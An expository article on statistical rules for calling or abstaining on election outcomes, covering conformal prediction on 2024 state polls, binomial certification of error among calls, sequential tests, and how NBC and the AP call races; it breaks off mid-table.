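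Cella and Martin's result has limited relevance to election calls. In the first case the failure occurs at α = 0.97, and nobody would call a race at that level. A forecaster who gave both candidates 50% in every race would satisfy the condition at every level below one half while using only single probabilities. A forecaster who knew the true process would also have valid probabilities. The result matters to someone who wants to bet on any claim at any price, but a newspaper that wants only a 5% limit on the chance of a wrong call can achieve it without imprecise probabilities.

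### Forty-four states in 2024

*Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to the election in which Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris. It used polls of 44 states from about a week before the vote. The other six states and the District of Columbia had no polls after Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate.

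The model estimates how far the polls in each state missed each party's support in 2016 and 2020, then corrects the 2024 polls by the same proportion. In those two elections, the polls understated Republican support by about a tenth and Democratic support by about 2%. In Pennsylvania, Harris led the 2024 poll average by 47.8% to 47.6%. The correction turned this into a Trump lead of 52.1% to 48.3% (the two figures don't have to add up to 100). Trump won the state by 50.4% to 48.7%.

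The corrected polls predicted the winner in all 44 states. The uncorrected poll average was wrong in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where wins would have given Harris exactly the 270 electoral votes she needed. But almost any correction towards Trump would have worked. According to the study's figures, subtracting any fixed amount between 1.7 and 5.8 points from Harris's poll lead in every state also predicts all 44 winners.

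Zheng and colleagues then estimated the chance that the model would name the wrong winner in each state. They first used a bootstrap, which simulates new polls and refits the model many times to see how much its answer varies. The bootstrap put the chance of error below 0.0001 in most swing states, including Michigan and Pennsylvania, and Zheng and colleagues rejected these figures as implausible. The figures were probably so low because the simulation carries each state's estimated poll bias over to 2024 unchanged, which leaves out the possibility that the polls would be wrong in a new way.

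For the conformal estimates, they fitted the model to 2020 data and used 2016 as the record of past cases. They compared each 2024 state only with 2016 states of the same political leaning, and counted every 2016 poll as a separate case. The last column below comes from another analysis that allows for bias in those polls.

| State | Lead after correction | Bootstrap chance of error | Conformal chance of error | Range allowing for poll bias |
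|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Trump +1.1 | 0.038 | 0.494 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Georgia | Trump +3.3 | below 0.0001 | 0.494 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Michigan | Trump +3.3 | below 0.0001 | 0.494 | 0.38–0.49 |
| Pennsylvania | Trump +3.8 | below 0.0001 | 0.494 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Arizona | Trump +4.4 | below 0.0001 | 0.494 | 0.32–0.45 |
| North Carolina | Trump +4.8 | below 0.0001 | 0.494 | 0.32–0.44 |
| Wisconsin | Trump +6.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.335 | 0.26–0.39 |
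| Florida | Trump +11.7 | below 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Ohio | Trump +14.9 | below 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.06–0.14 |
| New Hampshire | Harris +4.6 | below 0.0001 | 0.029 | 0.23–0.32 |

### Which states a 5% rule would have called

Suppose a forecaster had called every state whose conformal estimate was 0.05 or less.

- **Called for Harris (14):** California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Vermont and Washington.
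- **Called for Trump (11):** Florida, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, West Virginia and Wyoming.
- **No call (19):** Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Michigan, Minnesota, Missouri, Nevada, New Mexico, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin.

The call rate would have been 57%, and all 25 calls would have been right. They add up to 187 electoral votes for Harris and 93 for Trump, so the forecaster would not have called the presidency. The forecaster would have abstained in all three states that the poll average got wrong.

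Some of the decisions look odd, though. The rule abstains in Arkansas, which Trump won by 31 points, but calls New Hampshire, which Harris won by less than 3. The bootstrap estimates would also have produced a perfect record, with 43 calls and an abstention only in Maine. Since every call was right under both sets of estimates, this one election can't show which set is better.

### How far to trust the estimates

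Zheng and colleagues did this work after the result of the 2024 election was known. They had published the correction method in 2023, so its success in naming winners is a fairer test than the error estimates, which they designed later. They chose 2016 as the record because it resembled 2024. In both years Trump was the Republican candidate and a Democrat was in the White House, which a forecaster could have known beforehand. But they also cite a similarity seen "in hindsight", that pollsters and the media were too confident of a Democratic win in both years. They got similar results using 2020 as the record, which is reassuring, although they did that analysis after the election too.

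A bigger problem is that each score measures the gap between the model's corrected figure and a 2016 poll, not an actual result. The theory requires the true level of support among the people each pollster was sampling in 2016, which nobody can observe, so Zheng and colleagues used the poll itself. The 2016 polls understated Trump's support, so treating them as results makes it seem that Democrats usually do better than the corrected figures suggest. This makes calls for Trump look too risky and calls for Harris too safe, which would explain why New Hampshire and North Carolina have risk estimates of 0.029 and 0.494 despite corrected leads of almost the same size.

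In the further analysis, Zheng and colleagues try to correct this by subtracting random amounts of bias from the 2016 polls 200 times. They report the range covering the middle 90% of the resulting estimates. The whole range is above 0.05 in 12 of the 25 states that the 5% rule calls, including Florida, Ohio and New Hampshire. It is entirely below 0.05 in only ten states, each decided by about 20 points or more.

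The record also contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. The swing-state estimates are multiples of 1/170, which implies 169 past cases, but these are polls from about ten states in a single election. If each state counted once, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/11, or 0.09, and the forecaster couldn't have called any swing state at the 5% level. Exchangeability is also doubtful. Exchangeable cases can be related, but the new case must be related to the old ones in the same way as they are to each other. The 2016 polls share whatever errors affected polling that year, which a state in 2024 doesn't. The six estimates of 0.494 all equal 84/170, the largest multiple of 1/170 below one half, so they seem to be capped at that value and don't show which of the six states was closest.

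Finally, Zheng and colleagues define the chance of error given the true winner. In a state Trump wins, it is the probability that the model predicts Harris. A forecaster needs the probability that Trump wins when the model has predicted Harris, which can be very different. Suppose Trump wins 95 of 100 states and Harris wins 5, and the model is wrong 5% of the time whoever wins. On average, it will predict Harris in 4.75 of the states she wins and 4.75 of the states Trump wins. Half of its Harris predictions are then wrong, even though the chance of error by Zheng and colleagues' definition is 5% in every state.

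## Bounding the error among the calls actually made

Readers of a published call want to know how often such calls are wrong. Conformal prediction does not bound that rate, even when past races resemble the next one, because its 5% error limit applies to all races, including those with no call. Suppose a rule with 95% set coverage handles 1,000 two-candidate races and leaves out the winner in 50. If no set is empty, each of those 50 sets contains only the loser and is therefore a wrong call. If the rule made only 200 calls, a quarter of them were wrong.

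### Dividing by the call rate

Let c be the call rate. A rule that is valid at level α has an overall wrong-call rate of at most α, and dividing by c gives

error among calls ≤ α/c.

At α = 0.05, the bound is 10% for a rule that calls half of all races and 25% for one that calls a fifth. For a rule that calls one race in twenty, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. With three or more candidates, the error among calls may be lower, because some errors can occur in sets of two or more names.

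*Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) points out that users of conformal prediction are likely to focus on the sets with one member. One of its experiments used a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to classify 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad risks. At the 5% level, the sets contained an average of 1.789 of the two answers. If no set was empty, which seems safe to assume for such a weak model, 21.1% of them had one member. The same arithmetic gives the last two columns of the table below.

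| Level | Error, all cases | Call rate | Error among calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3% | 37.7% | 27% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 21.1% | 24% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 23% |

The overall error matches the level almost exactly, as expected from the theory. But lowering the level from 10% to 1% removed nearly nine-tenths of the calls and hardly improved the accuracy of the rest. The tree misclassified 37% of all applicants, and its probabilities did little to separate the safe cases from the doubtful ones.

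A forecaster with a batch of new cases can at least estimate the error rate among calls. Suppose there are n cases and m of them would get a call at level α. Johansson and colleagues show that those calls should contain nα errors on average, so the expected error rate is nα/m. For the 1,000 races above, this is 1,000 × 0.05/200, or 25%. On the loan data, these estimates were nearly perfect, while the models' own probabilities overstated their accuracy. The method would suit a forecaster calling the 435 US House districts, which all vote on the same day, but not one with a single race to call.

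### Why accurate probabilities avoid the problem

With two candidates and an accurate model, Crane and Martin's rule limits the chance of error on each call to α, so the average chance of error across calls is also at most α, however rarely the rule makes a call. If it calls a fifth of races at α = 0.05, then on average at most 5% of its calls are wrong, which amounts to at most 1% of all races.

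The model can leave out relevant information about a race as long as its probabilities are calibrated. Conformal prediction doesn't assume calibration, but its errors can be concentrated among the calls. A forecaster who distrusts the model's probabilities but still wants to limit the error among calls has to look at how past calls turned out.

### An upper limit from past calls

Suppose a forecaster calls every race in which the model gives the favourite at least a 90% chance. The forecaster can test this rule on past races that were not used to fit the model. If the rule calls m of those races and gets k wrong, the observed error rate is k/m. That rate may be low by chance, so the forecaster needs an upper bound on the true error rate.

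Clopper and Pearson published the standard limit in 1934. It is the error rate b that solves

Σ C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k.

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m calls are wrong. The left side is the chance of k or fewer wrong calls if the true error rate is b. A higher true rate would make so few wrong calls less likely, so the limit falls below the true rate in at most a fraction δ of records. With 4 wrong calls out of 200, the observed error is 2%, and the limit at δ = 0.05 is about 4.5%.

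The forecaster therefore chooses a target α, now the highest acceptable error rate among calls, and δ, the acceptable chance of missing a higher error rate because the record was lucky. If the limit b is at most α, the forecaster can certify the rule at α with confidence 1 − δ.

### How long a record it takes

If none of the past calls was wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. Certifying an error of at most α then takes

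m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

calls. For 5% error with 95% confidence, this is 58.4, so the forecaster needs 59 calls without a mistake. For 0.5% error it is 598. Each mistake in the record raises the requirement.

| Wrong calls in the record | Calls needed to certify 5% | Calls needed to certify 1% | Calls needed to certify 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 947 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 1,258 |

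Abstentions don't count towards these totals, so a forecaster who calls 40% of races needs about 148 past races to get 59 calls. A good rule can also fail the test. If its true error rate among calls is 1%, a fifth of the target, the chance of 59 correct calls in a row is only 55%.

The United States has held 60 presidential elections since 1788. A forecaster would need to have called 59 of them, all correctly, to certify an error rate below 5%. Certifying a rate below 0.5% would take almost 2,400 years of elections. A forecaster who correctly called all 19 elections from 1948 to 2020 could certify only that the error rate among calls is below 14.6%.

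Using state results doesn't shorten the wait by much, because the calls must be independent. If fifty states in one year count as about three independent contests, as estimated earlier, 59 independent calls would still take roughly 75 years. A 5% limit on the error of presidential calls therefore has to come from a model that people trust for reasons other than its track record.

Conformal prediction needs only 19 past races to make a call at the 5% level because its guarantee is weaker than the binomial limit. The binomial limit covers the calls alone, and it holds for at least 95% of records, while the conformal guarantee holds only on average across records.

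### Searching for the best threshold

A forecaster will usually want to try several thresholds and keep whichever allows the most calls. But each test has up to a δ chance of passing a threshold whose true error is too high, so testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by G, the number of thresholds. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) gives the resulting minimum number of calls for an error-free record as ln(G/δ)/(−ln(1 − α)). With 20 thresholds, the 59 calls become 117 and the 598 become 1,196.

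Another option is to choose the threshold on one part of the record and test only that threshold on the rest. This removes the need for a correction but leaves less data for each step. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses the proof-checking language Lean to judge mathematical answers, tries both approaches. When it used separate data to choose and test the threshold, 12 of 20 splits led to a certified threshold. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds without a correction, so it claims no guarantee.

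Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied binomial limits to modern image recognition. Their algorithm searches for a threshold in four steps.

1. Rank the past cases by how confident the model was in its top answer.
2. Put the threshold at the middle case. Compute the binomial limit for the cases at or above it, with δ divided by the number of thresholds the search will try.
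3. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold so that the rule makes more calls. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Keep halving the remaining range until one threshold is left, and report it with its limit.

A search through 5,000 cases tries only 13 thresholds, so the correction is small. It may be slightly too small, because the results at each threshold determine which one the search tries next. A strict Bonferroni correction would count every threshold the search might have reached.

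Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on three collections of photographs, with δ set to 0.001. They used about 5,000 past cases for each of the first two collections and 25,000 for the third, and measured the achieved error on separate groups of about the same size.

| Photographs | Target error among calls | Achieved error | Call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
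| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.13% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 4.74% | 48.8% |

On CIFAR-10, with a target error of 1%, the network still made calls on 78.6% of the photographs and was wrong on 0.92% of those calls. It was already right on about 93.5% of all the photographs, so it had few hard cases to avoid. Researchers still use the algorithm, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to programs that identify molecules from mass spectra.

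### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues turned the search for a threshold into a series of hypothesis tests. The forecaster lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the record, then tests for each one the hypothesis that the error rate among calls exceeds α. The p-value is the probability of at most the observed number of wrong calls if the error rate were exactly α. A small p-value certifies the threshold.

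The forecaster can use the Bonferroni correction here too, but testing the thresholds in a fixed order often works better. The forecaster starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones, and stops at the first failure. Every test can use the full δ, because the procedure can't certify any threshold whose true error is above α without certifying the first such threshold in the order. The chance of certifying that one is at most δ.

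The error rate among calls may not fall as the threshold rises, and this proof doesn't require it to. Suppose a record has 100 races with favourites above 90%, and four of them were upsets. If five of those 100 races had favourites above 99%, and one of the five was an upset, the observed error is 4% at the 90% threshold and 20% at the 99% threshold.

Starting with the strictest threshold can stop the procedure at once, because if only ten races qualify, even a perfect record can't certify 5%. Balaji instead uses data outside the record to choose a starting threshold that should produce enough calls to pass.

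When no threshold passes, the forecaster abstains in every case. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, then reports the outcome as "not certified" and the error among calls as undefined, never as zero. *ShiftGuard* states that the guarantee holds only if the past and future cases are independent draws from one population and the researcher fixes the model, its scores and the list of thresholds before seeing how the past cases turned out.

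### Limits that hold only on average

Some newer methods drop δ and control the error on average over possible records. This is easiest for the overall wrong-call rate, which can only fall as the threshold rises. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit it for a language model that may answer "I don't know". Their rule uses the lowest threshold at which

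(wrong answers in the record + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n counts all past questions, answered or not. With 1,000 questions and α at 0.05, the record may contain 49 wrong answers. If the model answered only 200 questions, almost a quarter of its answers were wrong, so a reader could easily mistake this limit for a stronger one.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes between the total harm from all the predictions someone acts on and the average harm per prediction acted on. Which one to limit depends on who bears the harm. A newspaper that can survive three retractions in a night needs a limit on the total, while a reader deciding whether to believe one headline needs a limit on the average.

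*LEC* (2025) limits the average error among calls by scoring each wrong call as 1 − α, each correct call as −α and each abstention as 0. The error among calls is at most α exactly when the expected score is zero or less. At α = 0.05, 19 correct calls offset one wrong call. The method adds a small correction for the limited size of the record.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the simplest rule, which picks the lowest threshold that meets the target α on past cases, can exceed that target by an amount that depends on the rule's stability. A rule is stable if adding or removing one past case hardly changes its performance. The paper measures instability by a number β and bounds the error among calls by α + β. But β is a share of all cases, including abstentions, so the excess among calls could be as large as β divided by the call rate. A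 β of 0.006 would add at most 0.75 percentage points at a call rate of 80%, but up to 6 points at 10%.

In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 past cases and a target of 90% correct calls, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Over 100 repetitions, the uncorrected rule landed slightly below 90%, and a version that allowed for β landed slightly above. Learn then Test, with δ at 0.1, was far more cautious, and its results varied more. It is more cautious because its guarantee applies to the forecaster's own record instead of the average one. A forecaster with only one record to rely on should probably accept the extra caution.

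Other recent work adds a minimum call rate to the guarantee. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets the call rate and the error among the calls made together. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) puts an upper limit on the error and a lower limit on the call rate in one certificate. The lower limit prevents a rule from passing by hardly ever making a call.

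### Separate limits for each kind of mistake

A single limit on the error among calls lets many safe calls offset a few poor ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a rule can meet such a limit overall and still exceed it within a minority group.

One remedy, which Sadinle and colleagues also worked out, is to set a separate limit for each true outcome. The rule may wrongly call for Democrats at most a share α₁ of the races that Republicans win, and for Republicans at most a share α₂ of the races that Democrats win. Reducing one error generally increases the other if the forecaster must call every race, but a forecaster who may abstain can meet both limits by defining two overlapping regions of evidence, one for each party. The forecaster calls a race when the evidence falls in only one region and abstains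 when it falls in both.

Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study how to do this with as few abstentions as possible, a problem they trace to Lei (2014). A forecaster who has to learn the regions from n past cases will abstain more than one who knows the true probabilities. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d measures how flexible the regions are. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, so halving the excess takes about four times as many cases. They also show that allowing no slack in the two limits can force a fixed rule to abstain everywhere, even if the forecaster knows the true probabilities. They avoid this by either permitting a small overshoot or letting chance decide some of the abstentions.

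A reader still can't judge from these limits how far to trust a call. Half of the calls for a party that seldom wins can be wrong even when the rule stays within both limits, as with Zheng and colleagues' estimates for 2024.

To limit the error among calls for each party, the forecaster should group past calls by the party called, not by the eventual winner, and apply the binomial limit to each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to test several limits at once by using the largest of their p-values. The forecaster doesn't have to divide δ between the parties, because the certificate requires both tests to pass, and if one party's true error is too high, its test has at most a δ chance of passing. With no errors in the record, certifying 5% for both parties takes 59 calls for each, or 118 in all.

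### Seven language models and a short record

Balaji tested how well binomial limits work when the record is short. Seven open language models answered school mathematics problems, and a separate score predicted whether each answer was right. The system accepted an answer, and so made a call, if the answer's score was above a threshold. The record contained between 67 and 158 problems. Balaji repeatedly redrew the split between past and new problems, for 1,000 trials in all, with δ set to 0.10 and a Bonferroni correction for up to 20 thresholds.

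The table shows four of the models, using the best-performing score, which is based on the model's internal activity. Each target is the share of all answers that the model gets wrong, so accepting every answer would roughly meet it.

| Model | Past problems | Target error | Trials with a certified threshold | Error among accepted answers (approx.) | Average call rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 16% | 93% | 8.5% | 72% |
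| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 34% | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 10% | 39% | 7% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 9% | 5% | 8% | 4% |

The average call rate counts a trial as zero if no threshold was certified. The most accurate model, Qwen3-8B, did worst because it had the strictest target and a short record of 74 problems. To certify a threshold, at least 58 of its answers had to fall above it with no mistakes among them, and the model got about seven of the 74 problems wrong.

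When Balaji lowered the error target for Qwen3.5-4B to 12%, the average call rate fell from 72% to 39%. At a 5% target, the system accepted fewer than one answer in a thousand with any model or score. Even with no errors, meeting that target would have required 104 accepted answers, and four of the seven models had fewer past problems than that.

Balaji's fixed-order procedure made better use of the same data. When the target error rate was three-quarters of each model's own, it raised the average call rate across models and scores from 5% to 16%, and the share of trials in which it certified a threshold from 10% to 28%.

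### When certificates are rare

A valid procedure can still issue certificates that are mostly wrong. Validity only requires that at most a share δ of all records lead to a certificate whose limit doesn't hold, and records that lead to no certificate count as successes. If the procedure issues a certificate for a share f of records, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/f. The 25% error among calls at a 5% level came from the same division.

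Balaji checked this with simulated data, for which the true error is known. In one setting, with 78 past cases and an 11% target, the standard procedure issued a certificate for only 0.4% of records, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Yet the failure rate across all records was at most 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%. In nearly every setting, the typical wrong certificate covered a rule whose true error was only 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, or 11.4% to 12.3% for an 11% target.

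Balaji therefore recommends publishing both the call rate and how often the procedure issues a certificate. At δ = 0.10, a procedure that certifies 10% of records gives no assurance about its certificates. If it certifies 28%, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong is at most 36%.

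## Calling a race while the votes are counted

A news organisation following the count can abstain at nine o'clock and call the race at ten, when more votes have arrived, whereas a forecaster who abstains before election day makes no further forecast before the result. Because abstaining only delays the call, the news organisation can set a very strict error level. But every new batch of votes is another chance to make a wrong call, and the first votes counted can be very different from the last.

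### How repeated tests add up

Suppose two candidates are exactly tied and officials count the ballots in random order. A forecaster tests the lead after every 200 ballots, up to 1,000, and calls the race the first time the lead is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. Each test alone has a 5% chance of producing a call, but the chance that at least one of the five produces one is about 14%. That chance would be 23% if the tests used separate ballots, but each test reuses all the earlier ballots, so the results tend to agree.

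Peter Armitage and colleagues worked out these figures in 1969.

| Number of tests at 5% | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

A forecaster who never stopped testing would be certain to make a call eventually, even in a perfect tie. If one candidate is barely ahead, about half of the calls name the trailing candidate, so testing five times instead of once raises the risk of that error from 2.5% to about 7%.

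If the forecaster knows there will be five tests, raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.41 brings the total error rate back to 5%. On election night, nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be. *How the Decision Desk Works* (Trussler, 2023), a guide written for the NBC Decision Desk, mentions hundreds of updates per state, and the models run again after each one.

### Wald's stopping limits

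Abraham Wald in the United States and George Barnard in England developed tests for accumulating data during the Second World War, as Fienberg (2011) recounts in *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings*. Wald's test compares two precise hypotheses, for example that candidate A has 52% of the ballots or that candidate B does. If A has a votes so far and B has b, the ballots are

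(0.52/0.48)ᵃ⁻ᵇ

times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. For a 5% error either way, Wald's limits are 0.95/0.05, or 19, and its inverse, 1/19. The forecaster calls the race for A when the ratio reaches 19, calls it for B when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise draws another ballot. Since (0.52/0.48)³⁷ is just over 19, this means waiting until someone leads by 37 votes. At 468 to 432 the forecaster keeps counting, and if the next ballot is for A, the forecaster makes the call.

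Any run of ballots that ends in a call for A is at least 19 times as probable if A has 52% of the vote as if B has 52%. Let e be the chance of a wrong call, which is the same for both candidates. Then e is at most (1 − e)/19, and therefore at most 5%.

With a true lead of 4 points, the test needs about 830 ballots on average, about half the 1,700 that a fixed-size sample would take. But the forecaster has to assume that the true lead is at least 4 points. If it is only 2 points, the test names the wrong candidate more than 18% of the time. The test also never ends in an abstention, because one candidate eventually leads by 37 ballots.

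### A range that holds at every moment

Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed the confidence sequence in the late 1960s, a method that doesn't assume any particular lead. It gives a range for A's true share after every ballot, and the chance that even one of these ranges leaves out the true share is at most α. The forecaster makes a call once the whole range lies on one side of 50%.

One version keeps a possible share p in the range as long as

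(n + 1) × C(n, a) × pᵃ × (1 − p)ᵇ > α,

where n is the number of ballots so far. The reasoning behind it is about betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with a dollar and bets against the claim that A's share is p, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the gambler spreads the dollar evenly over all the other possible shares, the winnings after n ballots are 1 divided by the left side of the formula. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone making fair bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. The rule with α = 0.05 drops p exactly when the gambler reaches 20 dollars, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping the true share.

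The table follows a count in which A has 53% at both looks.

| Ballots counted | A's votes | Ordinary 95% range | Range valid at every moment | Decision using the last range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 530 | 49.9% to 56.1% | 47.4% to 58.5% | No call |
| 10,000 | 5,300 | 52.0% to 54.0% | 51.1% to 54.9% | Call for A |

If A's share held steady at 53%, the forecaster could call the race after about 3,800 ballots. A single test planned in advance would need about 1,070. The forecaster needs more because they are free to look at the count at any time.

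A forecaster with accurate win probabilities doesn't have to adjust for repeated looks at the count. If the probability is 99.5% given everything counted so far, a call has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, however many times the forecaster has already looked. The 5% in a significance test is a different quantity, the share of tied races in which one test would produce a call. But win probabilities are hard to get right, and on election night that is mostly because of the order in which votes are counted. Wald's test and confidence sequences, as described here, need ballots in random order. Auditors can arrange that by drawing ballots at random from a finished count, but a news organisation has to use the votes in the order they are reported.

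### What the trailing candidate needs

Suppose a candidate is 12,000 votes behind with 40,000 votes outstanding, all of them for one of the top two. To catch up, the candidate must win the outstanding votes by 12,000, which means 26,000 to 14,000, or 65%. In general, with a lead of L and U votes outstanding, the trailing candidate needs a share of

½ × (1 + L/U).

Once U is smaller than L, the share is above 100% and the race is over. Before that, the forecaster has to judge whether 65% is realistic for these votes.

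Suppose the 40,000 votes come from areas where the trailing candidate has been getting 60%. If they were random draws from people who split 60–40, the candidate's share would have a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a point, and 65% would be 20 standard deviations away. The larger uncertainty is in the 60% estimate itself. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points, the trailing candidate has about a 5% chance of reaching 65%. To be 99.5% sure that the leader will win, the forecaster would need an estimate with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points or less.

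The number of outstanding votes matters just as much. If it turns out to be 60,000 instead of 40,000, the trailing candidate needs only 60% of them, the share the forecaster expects, and the race is a toss-up.

### Why the first votes mislead

Trussler illustrates the problem with an invented state of 15 counties, where the Democrat ends up with 58.2% of the vote. The first update contains 7,773 votes from five counties, and the Democrat has 27.8% of them. If those votes were a random sample, the Republican's lead would be 39 standard deviations from a tie. Both Wald's test and the confidence sequence would have immediately called the race for the wrong candidate.

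Real counts have similar patterns, because counties report at different speeds and officials count different kinds of ballot at different times. An early Republican lead can be the first sign of a comfortable win where officials count mail ballots first, PBS notes, but it may mean very little where they count them last.

Trussler improves the estimate in stages.

1. Using the statewide share of the votes counted so far gives an estimate that is far too low and gets close to the truth only at about the 12th of 18 updates.
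2. Using each county's own share where there is one, and weighting counties by expected turnout, gets close after about the eighth.
3. Comparing each reporting county with its result in the previous election, then applying the average shift to the counties that haven't reported, gives a reasonable estimate from the start.
4. Once some counties have finished counting, their turnout improves the estimate of how many votes remain elsewhere.

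The third stage works because counties tend to move together. In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro's share in the 2022 race for governor was about 7 points higher than Joe Biden's in 2020, and the gap was similar in most counties. But a few early counties can give a poor estimate of the shift. In Trussler's first update, the five counties had moved an average of 2.4 points towards the Democrat, almost entirely because of one county where the Democrat's share had risen from 71% to 83%. Trussler's code also has the sign reversed, so it applies a 2.4-point shift towards the Republican to the counties that have not yet reported. This error is probably part of the reason the estimate starts out slightly too low.

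Turnout is even harder to estimate. Trussler first guesses that it will be 95% of the previous election's. By the 12th update, four counties have finished counting, with turnouts of 68%, 70%, 88% and 91% of their previous levels. The average is 79%, but the four vary so widely that the number of votes left in the other 11 counties remains very uncertain.

Television forecasters faced this problem early. John Tukey, who later proposed the "not yet determined" verdict with Jones, led NBC's statistical team from 1962. According to Fienberg, the statisticians who designed NBC's system found turnout harder to project than the candidates' shares, and the team used a separate model for each. Its members were proud of their early and accurate calls. But Tukey always said it was "too soon" to publish the methods, which belonged to NBC and its parent company, and some of the details were probably lost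 when he died.

### How sure the desks want to be

Under the standard NBC stated for the 2020 election, which NBC Boston reproduces, the Decision Desk doesn't project a race until it is at least 99.5% confident of the winner and the last scheduled polls in the state have closed. By Chow's rule, a 99.5% threshold implies that a wrong call is 200 times as bad as an abstention, which makes sense when abstaining means waiting a few hours.

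The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose calls many other outlets use, gives no number. Its *How we declare winners*, updated on 30 October 2026, defines a race as won when "the trailing candidates no longer have a path to victory". The AP says it makes no projections and names no "apparent" or "likely" winners. NBC has an "apparent winner" category for races that it has projected but that may still depend on a recount or a check of the reported votes.

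The AP can decide that a trailing candidate has "no path to victory" before the outstanding votes are fewer than the lead, though some writers have taken the phrase to mean that a comeback is arithmetically impossible. *How does AP call races* (Meir, 2024) explains that AP analysts combine the count with past results, registration figures, estimates of the ballots left and VoteCast, a large survey of voters. For the most important close races, everyone on the decision team has to agree. The AP calls some lopsided statewide races the moment the polls close. Such a call is a forecast, though an extremely safe one, because the other candidate could still win in principle. If the count shows a large lead but past votes or VoteCast suggest a different outcome, the AP reviews the count before calling the race, according to OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024).

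The AP has also had fixed rules for abstaining. The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Associated Press determines election results* reports that in 2020 the AP might decline to call a race with a margin under 0.5 points. On election night it generally made no call in US House races with a margin under 1,000 votes, or in state legislative races with a margin under 2 points or 100 votes. According to an older question-and-answer page from the AP, it never calls a race when the margin is small enough to require a recount. The current policy is looser, since the AP may call a race that is eligible for a recount if the lead is too large for a recount to change the result.

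NBC and the AP both use the phrases "too early to call" and "too close to call", but with different meanings.

| Phrase | NBC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to call | One candidate may be well ahead but the desk is not yet sure enough, or there is too little data to know the margin | Officials are still counting votes in a competitive race |
| Too close to call | The desk is confident that the final margin will be under 5 points | There is no clear winner even after officials have counted everything except provisional and late-arriving absentee ballots |

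NBC uses "too close to call" to predict a narrow margin, and that prediction needs evidence of its own. The AP uses the phrase when the count is nearly over and there is still no clear winner. If a candidate is heading for a 4-point win with half the votes counted, NBC could therefore describe the race as too close to call, while the AP could describe it as too early to call.

### What 99.5% allows

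A midterm year has roughly 500 races for the House, the Senate and governor. A desk that called all of them, each with exactly 99.5% confidence, should expect two or three wrong calls. If the errors were independent, it would have only about an 8% chance of making none. In practice, most races are so lopsided that the chance of error is far below 0.5%, so an accurate desk should make fewer errors.

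A desk with a poor model will do worse. Deb, Roy and Das (2021), in *Modeling a sequence of multinomial data with randomly varying probabilities*, tried a similar rule on the 2020 state election in Bihar, India, where officials announced the count in 25 to 51 rounds per constituency. Their model treats each round as a sample of the constituency's votes, with some extra variation from round to round. After each round, they calculated every candidate's chance of winning. They called the race once at least half the votes had been counted, the leader had at least a 99.5% chance of winning, and the predicted margin was at least 5% of the remaining votes.

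| Final margin (votes) | Constituencies | Right calls | Wrong calls | No call |
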